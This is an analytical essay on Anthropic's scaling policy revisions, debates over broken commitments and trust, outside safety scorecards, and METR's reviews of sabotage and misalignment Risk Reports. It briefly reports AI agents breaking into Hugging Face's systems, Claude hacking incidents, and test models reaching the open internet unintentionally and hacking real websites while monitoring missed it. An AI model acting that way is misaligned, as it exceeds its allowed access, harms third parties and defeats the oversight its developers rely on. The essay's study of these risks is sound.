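In the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused part of its training after security incidents. Its policy commitments did not require the pause, because they cover highly capable models and competitors' behaviour, not security failures. The company used the freedom to pause that it had written into version 3.1.

Anthropic went further in the autumn. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up. Anthropic also delayed the early training of its next model from November to January, and planned to use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security projects and set up computers that would better protect its model weights. It would also wait 14 days before using any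 newly trained model for AI research.

Amodei said the six-week delay was a precaution and that no particular safety or security risk had caused it. He announced the setbacks to launches, which he called "costly delays", 11 days after the company's shares began trading. The company slowed down without a binding rule requiring it to, which is fairly good evidence for Karnofsky's claim that version 3.0 was not a decision to go ahead whatever the risk.

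The competitive conditions were unusually favourable, though. Politicians and the public had become more worried since the summer, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei had already called for the whole industry to slow down, and Anthropic ran less risk of looking deluded than it would have in February. Concern had grown because of an attack everyone could see, rather than a company's announcement that a model had crossed a threshold. That fits Karnofsky's doubts about thresholds, but it also suggests political support can change faster than he had assumed.

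The delay was also short compared with what the old policy might have required. Karnofsky had feared that Anthropic would have to pause, potentially for years, while it built defences against state-backed thieves. Six weeks is long enough to improve security, but he had given no reason to think Anthropic could build defences of that kind in that time.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the steps, that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Anthropic was willing in November, but its training delay ends on a set date, whereas version 1.0 would have made the company wait until named protections were in place. In 2023, Hubinger had criticised the campaign for a six-month pause because its supporters could not say what conditions should be met before training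 resumed.

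## Was a promise broken, and what happened to trust?

Several people on LessWrong took roughly the view that version 3.0 was a better policy but that Anthropic still broke a promise by adopting it. Judging that view means looking at what Anthropic had written, what its employees told people the policy meant, and what anyone did because they believed those statements.

### What Anthropic had written

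Anthropic did not violate its policy by dropping the pause commitment. The board could always amend the policy, and Anthropic had warned in a 2024 footnote that it might lower its safeguards if rivals were careless.

Zvi Mowshowitz thought the company had broken its word anyway. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* (1 April 2026), he wrote that the footnote sounded like a provision for emergencies, not a statement that Anthropic would hold back only if every important rival did too. He added that the footnote was about following a rival across a threshold, when Anthropic's own models would add little risk, whereas he read version 3.0 as showing that the company was now willing to cross first.

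Oliver Habryka made a similar point in a comment on Holden Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that if Anthropic had always meant to keep its policy only as long as other companies adopted equivalent ones, it could have said so in the text.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whose replies Mowshowitz quoted at length, thought the drafting was partly to blame because no version had made clear what a "commitment" meant in a document that everyone expected to change, or what should follow if the company broke one. He added that Anthropic had no secret internal version that was clearer.

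Karnofsky denied that Anthropic could revise its promises whenever it liked. He had begun pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025, and it took a year of effort. But outsiders could not see that effort. According to Thomas, staff could follow early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025, and even more of them had been able to see drafts close to the final text for at least three months. Anthropic published two revisions of the policy during that year, and both kept the promise to pause. So for about a year the public was reading a promise that Karnofsky, one of the company's main advisers on the policy, was trying to remove.

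Under Karnofsky's post, an Anthropic employee wrote that AI companies were unlikely to pause because of a policy alone if they did not already think pausing was a good idea. A commenter replied that everyone had known from the start that a pause would look like a bad idea in the middle of a race. In the commenter's view, the reason to promise one in advance was to make other companies certain that Anthropic would stop anyway, and so influence their decisions before that point. The commenter compared this with nuclear deterrence, in which retaliation helps nobody once the missiles are in the air, but the certainty of it may stop anyone from launching them.

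The comparison is weak in one respect, because retaliation deters an enemy who fears it, whereas Karnofsky thought some of Anthropic's rivals would welcome its pause. But the commenter was right that a promise adds very little if it binds a company only when the company would have acted that way anyway. It is also hard to dispute the commenter's narrower claim that, because Anthropic's promise turned out not to be credible, nobody found out what effect a credible one would have had.

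### What employees said it meant

Habryka's main evidence was what Anthropic employees had told him. He wrote that they had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him there so he could not steer towards the Sirens.

Habryka was usually asking about a separate promise, not to advance AI capabilities, which he believed Anthropic had made and then broken. Many employees disputed this. In almost every conversation, he said, they contrasted that vague promise with the policy, which they called an explicit commitment he should absolutely hold the company to. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements he had found clear and consistent.

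Nobody else can check those private conversations, so he also cited a public one from 2023, in which Evan Hubinger dismissed a critic's doubts about the pause conditions as lazy. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, also of Anthropic, marked his agreement with Hubinger's comment.

Hubinger replied that the quotation did not support Habryka's point. A critic had complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, and Hubinger had answered that it did. He said he had not been discussing whether Anthropic might later change those conditions.

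Habryka applied the same defence to a hypothetical case. Suppose he assured a LessWrong user that the site's privacy policy committed it never to share private messages, and scolded the user for not having read it. Suppose that a week later he invoked a clause that let him change the policy, and sent everyone's messages to third parties. He could hardly tell the user that they had only been discussing what the old policy contained.

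Habryka thought that a company has not committed to pausing if it can cancel the commitment at any time, because a pause then depends on whether its leaders think it is a good idea. He noted that the critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause. The prediction market that came out of the 2023 exchange also had no exception for changes to the policy. Mowshowitz reported that the market's probability of a pause was about 0% by April 2026.

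Hubinger was right that the policy stated its conditions, and he never said it would stay the same. But he had also insisted in that thread that Anthropic had committed to pause, and a bet on whether the company would pause is about what it would actually do. A reader in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic would pause if its protections were not ready.

Habryka's argument complicates his own charge, though. If Anthropic's power to amend the text meant it had never made a commitment, it had none to break in 2026. The fault would then lie mostly in the assurances, because employees described a revocable plan as irrevocable.

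The most persuasive evidence comes from Thomas, because employees rarely criticize their current employer like this in public and his account broadly agrees with Habryka's. He thought Habryka had taken Hubinger's comment out of context, but expected that this kind of thing had happened. He wrote that the company's general tone, much of version 1.0 and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they proved to be. He called this "pretty poor judgement", said it deserved criticism, and included himself among those who had acted poorly.

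### The warning about ASL-4 security

Habryka had also warned that Anthropic would be unable to keep an important part of the promise. Employees told him at events that the company aimed to protect its models from state-backed hackers, and would pause if it could not. Habryka, who has only an amateur background in computer security, thought this was absurd. He told people, online and in person, to assume that Anthropic would change the ASL-4 security standard before having to meet it.

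Habryka wrote that almost every Anthropic employee he spoke to dismissed this. By his account, many told him that he must be bad at thinking about security and should defer to Jason Clinton, one of the company's security leaders. They said Clinton believed Anthropic was on track. Habryka named Ryan Greenblatt as someone who could confirm how often he had complained.

Karnofsky's post largely supports the forecast, since he saw no way to build such protections in time without stopping or nearly stopping development. He also disclosed that when he was promoting these policies, he already thought companies could not make their models safe from theft by states if very powerful AI came soon. He still thought it useful to start by agreeing that such security was desirable, and to "figure something out" later if AI came quickly and regulation did not.

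That was a defensible way to start a discussion about standards. Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic then and did not write its policy. But people who read version 1.0 as a promise could not have known that one of the people behind the idea already expected part of it to prove impossible.

One commenter asked whether Habryka was too pessimistic, given that the US government already used Claude to process classified information. Others answered that securing a copy on government servers does not protect the copies of the same weights in other data centres. Anthropic could keep the weights only on highly secure machines, but one commenter guessed that this would mean shutting down its consumer product and losing 99% of its income.

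People have decades of experience with computer security, and specialists know that attackers usually have the advantage. Habryka thought that if Anthropic's staff were badly overconfident there, they deserved less trust when they judged problems such as whether a model has hidden goals. This is fair criticism of the people he talked to, but it is weaker evidence about the company's formal assessments, because an employee chatting at an event may not know what the security team believes.

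### Who relied on the promise

The LessWrong user aysja commented on Karnofsky's post that many people had relied on the commitment to pause, "making career decisions on the basis of" it. aysja thought few people would have predicted that Anthropic would drop the commitment.

Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in such claims, but he was surprised by how rarely anyone said who had promised what, or who had made important plans because of it. He had mostly just seen the quotation from Hubinger. He couldn't remember coming across such a case himself, though he had only been at Anthropic for about a year, and he did not have a clear idea of who had been harmed or who was responsible.

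This was a reasonable thing to ask, and the replies did not name anyone who had taken or refused a job because of the policy. There is some less direct evidence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, asked Anthropic's staff whether the company had used the commitments in several ways:

- to dismiss critics;
- to recruit people who cared about safety;
- to argue for voluntary promises when governments might have considered stricter laws;
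- to attract investors who cared about safety, which he thought plausible but could not confirm.

Thomas replied that the policy had "definitely played some role" in recruitment, though a smaller one than talk of not pushing the frontier. He disagreed about regulation, because he thought the policy was meant to make if-then rules easier to turn into law. He declined to discuss fundraising, but said that Anthropic's first big round had closed well before the policy existed.

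In a November essay quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Dario Amodei also says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, so that those companies will copy the practice. He does not say that the scaling policy was one of these practices. But if candidates do choose Anthropic for its safety practices, its best-known safety policy probably influenced at least some of them.

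In a LessWrong comment, an Anthropic employee listed things that would lead them to quit, including a severe or wilful violation of the policy, or misleading the public about it. After version 3.0, another user asked why the rewrite did not count as one of these. The user argued that following the amendment procedure did not matter much if Anthropic was always going to change the policy once it became too burdensome. If version 3.0 did not violate even the spirit of the old policy, the user could not think what would, short of the employee deciding that Anthropic was bad for the world overall.

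Habryka described a different kind of reliance. People often told him that it was important for America to beat China in AI. When he answered that China would steal the models, they would say that Anthropic had committed to preventing that, so it must be possible. He believed that some of them would have chosen other strategies if they had known how hard it was to prevent theft.

Someone who knew the AI security field replied that they had never heard anyone in it cite Anthropic's policy as a reason to work on such strong protections. This person thought RAND's report on model security had more influence. Habryka explained that he meant people outside the security field, including leaders in effective altruism.

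Some people probably relied on the promise, but nobody has shown how many or what they lost by doing so. Most people take a job for several reasons and could not say what they would have done if one of those reasons had been missing. People who joined Anthropic and now own valuable shares may also feel no need to complain.

Anthropic could have benefited from the impression even if it harmed no particular person. Mowshowitz quotes Habryka as saying that senior staff got "social license" to work at an AI company and that critics left them alone. Habryka did not expect these employees to say they had been deceived, because they had helped write the policy and almost certainly helped change it.

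### Answering for a promise that was right to drop

Mowshowitz began his April essay by thanking Anthropic for the advance notice. If the company was not going to keep its promises, he thought, saying so in advance showed more integrity than breaking them quietly later, and much more than changing the policy just before a release. But he still believed Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, and had made future trust harder, both between companies and governments and between Anthropic and its critics.

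He stressed that almost nobody wanted Anthropic to keep the old commitments purely because it had made them, even if that led to a senseless pause. The pseudonymous user 1a3orn had observed that critics of the change tended to talk about promises and duties, and its defenders about consequences. Habryka answered that both sides were right. He thought Anthropic should never have published the old policy, which was unworkable for a company with its aims, and was correct to abandon it. But he also thought that people who break promises should answer for them.

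Habryka thought Anthropic should stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but that the policy shouldn't be its reason for doing so. If it stopped because of the policy, he thought, it would look as though it had accidentally promised to drop out of the race and now wanted to hold everyone else back.

This position is more coherent than it may sound. If a man promises to lend a friend his car but then needs it to drive someone to hospital, he is right to break the promise, but he still owes the friend an explanation and perhaps should pay for a taxi. If he could easily have foreseen the problem, he also deserves some blame for promising. Habryka and Mowshowitz both thought Anthropic could have foreseen the problem with its own promise.

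Karnofsky wrote that if he had expected people to see every loosening of the policy as dishonourable, he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version. He had always thought of that version as a draft and was frustrated that people treated it as a "sacred cow". He wanted them to judge carefully whether each change was good, without presuming that a looser policy must be worse.

Mowshowitz replied that the policy was supposed to work through this kind of anger. Nobody could sue Anthropic for ignoring a voluntary document, so the main deterrent to breaking it was that people would be upset. Karnofsky's own account partly supports this, since he had hoped that fear of embarrassment would drive companies to meet their standards. A company that relies on embarrassment to enforce its promises cannot also ask people not to mind when it withdraws one. But Karnofsky is right that heavy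 blame for every revision leads companies to promise little, which would leave outsiders with less to enforce.

Anthropic's staff differed in how much responsibility they accepted. Karnofsky wrote that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that he didn't think it was making "any kind of U-turn". He also said that if all of its competitors were openly doing the right thing about catastrophic risk, Anthropic was "committed to doing as well or better". Mowshowitz objected to the word "committed". Habryka also objected when Thomas said that Anthropic was committed to reporting on its internal models, and suggested "intending" instead. A LessWrong commenter preferred "Anthropic's policy is to do X", which sounds more definite than an intention but doesn't imply that the policy will never change.

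In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details* (2026), Mowshowitz concluded that the policy's central principle was now trust, because Anthropic can change the policy at any time and its standards mostly come down to making a strong argument. He called it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He thought three parts would matter most: the regular Risk Reports, the Roadmap, and the requirement that Anthropic's leaders, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust give approval before big advances in capability.

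In April he also said that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost, he would say publicly that he had been wrong. The six-week training delay Anthropic announced in November is an obvious candidate, though it is debatable whether six weeks is an extended period.

### Those who distrusted Anthropic before 2026

Many critics saw the rewrite as part of a pattern. Ruben Bloom, a longtime member of the LessWrong team, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him in 2022 that he could worry less because the company was committed to not pushing the frontier. When Anthropic abandoned that commitment, he wrote, the scaling policy became the reason to worry less, and now that had gone too.

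The evidence for the earlier promise is mostly private. One LessWrong user remembered hearing in a group conversation that it had been more like Anthropic's "de facto strategic priorities at the time" than an explicit commitment. The user regretted that everyone there, including Anthropic staff, had shrugged and moved on. Mowshowitz accepted that the company may never have strictly made the promise, but he had been under the impression that it had. He thought Anthropic should have known that people were making major decisions based on that impression and should have corrected them.

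Mikhail Samin made the fullest case against Anthropic before the rewrite, arguing in November 2025 that the company was untrustworthy and would remain so unless its governance changed. He accused its leaders of misleading people, of holding contradictory positions that kept moving closer to OpenAI's, and of lobbying to weaken regulation. He accepted that the staff largely shared the values of effective altruism, but thought nobody knew what the company would do when it mattered most. He suggested questions for employees to ask themselves, Amodei and the board.

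Some readers thought Samin had been careless. One complained that it was hard to tell which of his statements followed from his evidence and which he had inferred because they seemed plausible, such as what a particular co-founder "would have known". This reader sympathised with his frustration at people who naively trusted Anthropic, but thought outsiders underestimate how much an AI company's leaders have to handle at once and how easily broadly trustworthy people can get some of it wrong.

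This exchange took place three months before version 3.0. Samin's general warning looks more credible after what followed, although being right about one commitment does not prove his other accusations.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, also asked people to notice that he had been right to call the policy empty. He wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in it at all. One LessWrong user searched for where he had called it empty and found general scepticism about company policies and about Anthropic's public relations, but no published prediction that this policy would fail.

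Another user remembered Yudkowsky making such predictions to Anthropic staff at a conference in 2024, with more than 30 people in the room. The first user agreed that the people who were there should give Yudkowsky credit, but argued that a two-year-old memory of a conversation was of little use to others. Samin had written down his distrust in advance, so anyone can check it.

### What the threads can show about opinion

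Many of the harshest critics in 2026 already had little trust in Anthropic, so their criticism is poor evidence that trust was lost. One commenter under Karnofsky's post wrote that they weren't angry that the policy had been weakened because they had already assumed it would be. Another had also expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments, and was saddened mainly that Karnofsky seemed to take so little responsibility for improving regulation.

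Reports of changed views are more informative. Rob Bensinger, a longtime MIRI staff member, wrote that he was slowly coming to a darker view of AI companies. He thought he might have predicted Anthropic's and OpenAI's behavior better if he had assumed that people there would find shallow excuses for breaking promises. Habryka wrote that Anthropic had failed to set reasonable expectations so often that it was very hard to have any non-adversarial relationship with it. He added that Karnofsky's post helped.

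Others did not become more hostile, and some approved. The researcher known as davidad wrote that voluntary slowdowns had been a nice idea in 2024 but were no longer a plausible route to an international agreement, and that Anthropic was "doing good here". Sam Bowman of Anthropic agreed and said the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop. He did not endorse davidad's further argument that racing was now the right move.

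These people chose to write, and most were already known for their opinions on Anthropic. Their comments show which arguments people made, and that at least a few well-informed users trusted the company less after the rewrite. Nobody surveyed the community before and after it, so we don't know how many users felt the same way.

Where people work may reveal as much about their trust in Anthropic as what they post. Habryka roughly guessed that almost half of the people with real talent for AI safety worked there. If he is close, a large part of the community trusts the company enough to join it, or at least thinks they can do more good from inside. Many of those people have financial or professional reasons not to criticise it in public.

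LessWrong's custom of criticising arguments and not the people who make them usually improves discussion, but it may also keep some reasons for distrust out of the comments. One commenter was astonished that people had written so much about the new policy without mentioning money, and blamed this custom for the silence. The commenter wrote that Amodei was about to become a billionaire through Anthropic's stock-market listing, and that Karnofsky would too, through his marriage.

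Distrust continued into the autumn. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares of MIRI, who posts as So8res, argued on 19 November that Anthropic did not act sensibly even by its leaders' own beliefs. Anthropic's leaders say they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than others. Soares was unsure whether this could justify building such a dangerous technology, but he was confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

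Soares's example was a television interview from September, in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Soares wrote that Amodei changed the subject to an employee who had recently resigned, and came closest to answering when he said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". This argument barely relied on the scaling policy. By then, the dispute was about whether the company's leaders were candid, and a safety policy could not settle that.

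### Calvin's list and Amodei's answer

In October 2026, Amodei answered Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had included version 3.0 in a list of reasons for doubt. The argument began with a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. The bill would have replaced significant parts of state AI law with federal rules.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft had been shared with a few congressional offices and did not contain everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought this missed the central objection, because people treat a circulated bill as a statement of what its sponsor is asking for. On 19 October, Calvin wrote that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue (quoted in Constantin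 2026, *I take responsibility*).

Calvin asked, in effect, what kind of company Anthropic was, and listed nine reasons for doubt. Amodei replied on X on 21 October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, set out the list and summarised the reply:

| Calvin's reasons for doubt | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team designing Anthropic's own chips; deals for $500 billion of computing power; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks; huge internal spending on faster AI research | Ordinary business that began before he called for the industry to slow down |
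| Version 3.0's loss of the unilateral commitment to slow or stop; a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules for models used inside the company | Changes that the company needed for flexibility |
| A letter to Congress, later withdrawn in part, that blamed Claude's hacking incidents on misconfiguration; the remark that "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill | Things that Anthropic could have handled better, and for which he took responsibility |

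Amodei then listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic money and improved safety. They included supporting California's AI safety law at a politically risky time, supporting export controls, refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, and giving 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. He said the company's defences against biological misuse were so strict that biologists joked about them and rivals used them as a selling point against Anthropic.

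His most striking example was Mythos, a class of models that Anthropic had in February but did not release generally until June, when it had better protections against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Constantin quotes Amodei as saying the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

Mowshowitz was delighted that Amodei had replied at length, and agreed that Anthropic had given up a lot by making the choices. But he thought that other legitimate considerations, not always obvious to the public, had compelled the company to make several of them. When Amodei repeated in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, Mowshowitz again replied that it sometimes made sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes did not.

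The Mythos delay supports Amodei more than he may have intended. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in the same month it first had these models, and the new policy no longer mentioned cyberattacks. The company still waited four months for cyber protections, though nothing in the policy required it to. That is good evidence about its leaders' judgement, which outsiders now mostly depend on.

However, it does not answer Calvin's complaint about version 3.0. Calvin was worried about a case where Anthropic says in advance that it will stop, but its leaders later decide that stopping would be a mistake. Amodei's examples are all costly choices that he believed in when he made them.

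## How outside trackers and reviewers scored the policy

Several outside groups have scored Anthropic's policy, and some of the scorers had already argued about it on the forums. METR has also reviewed parts of the company's Risk Reports, with access to nonpublic material.

| Tracker | Who runs it | What it mainly covers | Result for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's ratings | SaferAI, the French nonprofit that Simeon Campos founded | The written policy | 2.2 out of 5, then 1.9 (October 2024); 35% (July 2025) |
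| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | What companies do about extreme risks | First place in 2024 and 2025, with less than half the points |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Policy, conduct and openness together | C (December 2024); C+ (July and December 2025) |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | The Midas Project, an American watchdog group | Whether companies kept the promises they made at the 2024 Seoul summit | Had a policy long before the deadline |

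### SaferAI's downgrade of version 2.0

SaferAI published its first ratings in early October 2024. It scored companies from 0 to 5 on how well they identified risks, decided how much risk to tolerate, and reduced it. In his 2023 essay, Campos had accused Anthropic of neglecting these same steps, so the ratings largely turned his forum argument into scores. Anthropic still came first, with 2.2 out of 5.

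Version 2.0 of the policy took effect on 15 October. SaferAI responded by lowering its score to 1.9, or 38%, which put Anthropic in the "weak" category with OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some later articles mistakenly attach these two figures to version 3.0, but LessWrong users were already discussing the downgrade in autumn 2024, and SaferAI had switched to percentages by the summer of 2025.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said Anthropic had replaced precise definitions with general descriptions. His main example was autonomy. He said version 1.0 required ASL-3 protections once a model passed half of a set of tasks, while the later policy described its new AI research threshold more generally.

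If a model passed 60% of the autonomy tasks under version 1.0, an outsider who knew only that figure could tell that Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 protections. Under version 2.0, the same result would lead only to more testing and a judgement by the company's leaders. To tell whether the protections were required, an outsider would need to see the staff's written case and know what the leaders count as good enough.

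Papadatos had the same complaint about the protections. Anthropic now described what the protections should achieve and said it would show later that they did. He thought this would let the company lower its standards when competition became intense. He had expected the policy to become more specific as the technology matured, and was worried that it had become less specific.

His example compares two things that aren't quite equivalent, because the research threshold was added to the autonomy tasks and didn't replace them. But he was right about the effect, since a test score alone could no longer trigger the protections.

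The downgrade is also slightly at odds with Campos's 2023 essay, in which he complained that the numbers in version 1.0 measured a model's abilities and not the chance of a disaster. A year later, his organisation cited one of those numbers as an example of the precision that Anthropic had lost. The two positions are compatible if an imperfect number is better than none because outsiders can check it, but then version 1.0 deserved a bit more credit than Campos gave it.

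SaferAI rated Anthropic again in July 2025, when version 2.2 was in force. Anthropic got 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI had changed its method, so Anthropic's fall from 38% doesn't prove that the policy had got worse.

The new method used 65 criteria, and SaferAI later applied it to twelve companies, which scored between 8% and 35%. SaferAI calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 52%. Almost no company had stated a numerical limit on risk, named the abilities at which it would pause development, or searched systematically for unknown dangers. The lack of numerical limits and the lack of systematic searches for unknown dangers had been two of Campos's main complaints in 2023.

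### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman started AI Lab Watch in April 2024 and announced it on LessWrong. He listed things that AI companies should do to prevent extreme risks, gave each a weight, and scored the companies on them. He rebuilt the scorecard in April 2025, with categories such as preventing misuse, preparing for very strong security, and guarding against models that secretly work against their developers. The 2025 scores predate version 3.0 by ten months, so they don't assess the current policy.

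The link with the forums is direct, because Stein-Perlman also wrote the LessWrong critique of version 2.0 and its use of "routinely".

AI Lab Watch's scores depend on one person's opinion of which actions matter most. Someone who weighted security and published safety research differently would get different totals from the same facts. But Stein-Perlman published his criteria, so readers could see where they disagreed with him. He had also publicly corrected his own mistake about the "yellow line", which is a good sign in a reviewer.

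### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter, published the first AI Safety Index in December 2024. The institute's staff collect evidence about each company and invite it to answer a survey. A panel of outside experts then gives each company letter grades in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks and governance. The first panel included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

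Anthropic received a C in that edition, and no other company scored above D+. Its grade rose to C+ in July 2025 and stayed there in December, when OpenAI also reached C+ with a slightly lower average. In both 2025 editions, no company scored higher than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that might surpass people.

The overall grade is a fairly weak measure of the scaling policy. In July 2025, for example, the Institute praised Anthropic for testing biological risks with human participants, for its alignment research and for not training on users' data. Only the first has much to do with the policy, and a company could do all three without a scaling policy.

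The Institute isn't neutral either. It had campaigned for a pause, which could make it harsh towards every company developing frontier AI. But one of its co-founders, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first big funding round, which could make it lenient towards Anthropic. Independent graders reduce both problems, although the Institute still chooses the graders and the questions.

### The promises made at Seoul

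At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Midas Project set up its tracker to see whether they did. Anthropic had published version 1.0 of its policy about seventeen months before the deadline, so it met this requirement.

The companies also made a more demanding promise, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Version 3.0 is harder to reconcile with that promise than earlier versions were, because Anthropic no longer says it will stop in every such case. Anthropic could answer that it still guarantees ASL-3 protections at its biological thresholds. At the higher thresholds, though, it has mostly turned the requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, and a tracker that only records whether a framework exists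 would miss that change.

METR lists these policies but doesn't grade them. According to its research page, it has also compared twelve of them to find their common elements, including capability thresholds and security for model weights. The comparison is useful to someone writing a policy or a law, but it doesn't show whether the common elements are good practice. SaferAI's figure of 52% suggests that even combining the best parts of all the policies would leave large gaps.

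### Why the scores disagree

Between the end of 2024 and July 2025, Anthropic fell in SaferAI's ratings and rose in the AI Safety Index. Changes in method explain some of this, but the two ratings also measured different things. Anthropic loosened the text of its policy twice during those months, which would tend to lower a rating of the text. It also put ASL-3 protections in place for Claude Opus 4 before it had proof that they were necessary, which would tend to raise a rating of its conduct.

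Rating a policy on its text also lets a company earn points for a promise it cannot keep. Anthropic got the highest of its three SaferAI ratings, 2.2, for version 1.0. That version committed the company to protections at later levels that Holden Karnofsky said it could not have built in time without more or less stopping development. SaferAI could hardly have accounted for private doubts it didn't know about, but a reader who took the 2.2 as a forecast of Anthropic's behaviour would have been misled.

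Zvi Mowshowitz no longer reads the thresholds literally. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he wrote that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, he expected Anthropic or another leading company to change the threshold or find a way around it. If a model was obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, he expected the company to treat it as though it had crossed. He would still like companies to make some real sacrifices to honour thresholds they now think are wrong, because he thinks they will always find reasons to make an exception when they are in a hurry to release something.

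If he is right, conduct matters more than text. But outsiders can see only part of a company's conduct, such as whether Anthropic delayed a release, and not how well it guards its weights. Trackers therefore often rely on what a company discloses, which favours companies that write long reports. Anthropic's reports are very long, and the one from August 2026, the Risk Report, runs to 186 pages.

Anthropic ranked first, or at least tied for first on letter grade, in all three scored comparisons, but none gave it a high mark by an absolute standard. A LessWrong user who calls Anthropic the most careful company and one who calls its safeguards inadequate could both correctly cite any of these scorecards as support.

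### METR's reviews of the Risk Reports

Risk Reports gave outsiders something more substantial to check than a policy's wording. METR has done most of the formal checking, starting with two narrower reports that Anthropic wrote before version 3.0. These covered the risk of sabotage, in which a model uses its access to a company's systems to do harm.

| Review published | What METR reviewed | Access | Conclusion |
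|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Pilot sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, with other material | Agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk |
| 12 March 2026 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, with other material | Risk very low but not negligible; some of the reasoning weak |
| 8 May 2026 | Section on automated research in the February Risk Report | Some private material | Risk very low, but the report did not show it |
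| 20 October 2026 | Section on misalignment in the August Risk Report | Anthropic's internal version of the report only | Risk low, according to Mowshowitz's summary |
| 5 November 2026 | Section on automated research in the August Risk Report | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Risk low, but an early warning threshold may have been crossed |

METR does not accept payment for this work, although Anthropic and other companies have given it access to their models and tokens to run them. It also proposed this kind of policy, so it has some reason to want the policies to look worthwhile, but its reviews have not been especially lenient.

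METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a pilot in which Anthropic argued that its models did not pose a significant risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR agreed, but distinguished this kind of review from an independent assessment. A reviewer who starts with the company's argument can find mistakes in it, but may miss a danger the company left out. Anthropic's report team largely accepted the criticisms it received, but thought more time would have resolved some of the disagreements.

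METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

#### A small survey and a missing answer

The May review was the first review of a Risk Report under version 3.0. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) thought the survey showed very little, because Anthropic had asked too few people, offered answer choices that were too coarse, and framed the questions badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

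Suppose a company asks 20 randomly chosen researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and all of them say no. As many as 14% of the company's researchers could still think the answer is yes. If one of the 20 had left the question blank, the company would know slightly less. The researchers could also all be wrong. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had worked 19% slower.

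METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which focused on whether a model could fully automate research. A model that greatly sped up research without fully automating it could contribute to the same danger.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic planned to revise the public report in response. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

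Anthropic therefore had the right answer without showing that it was right. That may be enough while models are clearly too weak to be dangerous, since other evidence will support the same conclusion, but it will not be enough for a model close to the threshold. Under version 3.0, much of a Risk Report's value is supposed to come from the quality of its argument.

#### The August report

Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports, but the August one changed his mind. He thought Anthropic had revealed a lot that it didn't have to, including some alarming mistakes, and he became moderately more positive about the company. He still found several arguments weak. For example, Anthropic listed eight ways in which a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe, explained why each was unlikely, and treated the list as sufficient. Mowshowitz objected that this gave little evidence about dangers Anthropic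 hadn't thought of.

He also doubted Anthropic's claim that its monitoring would catch a model behaving very badly. In one set of tests, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI led it to review its records.

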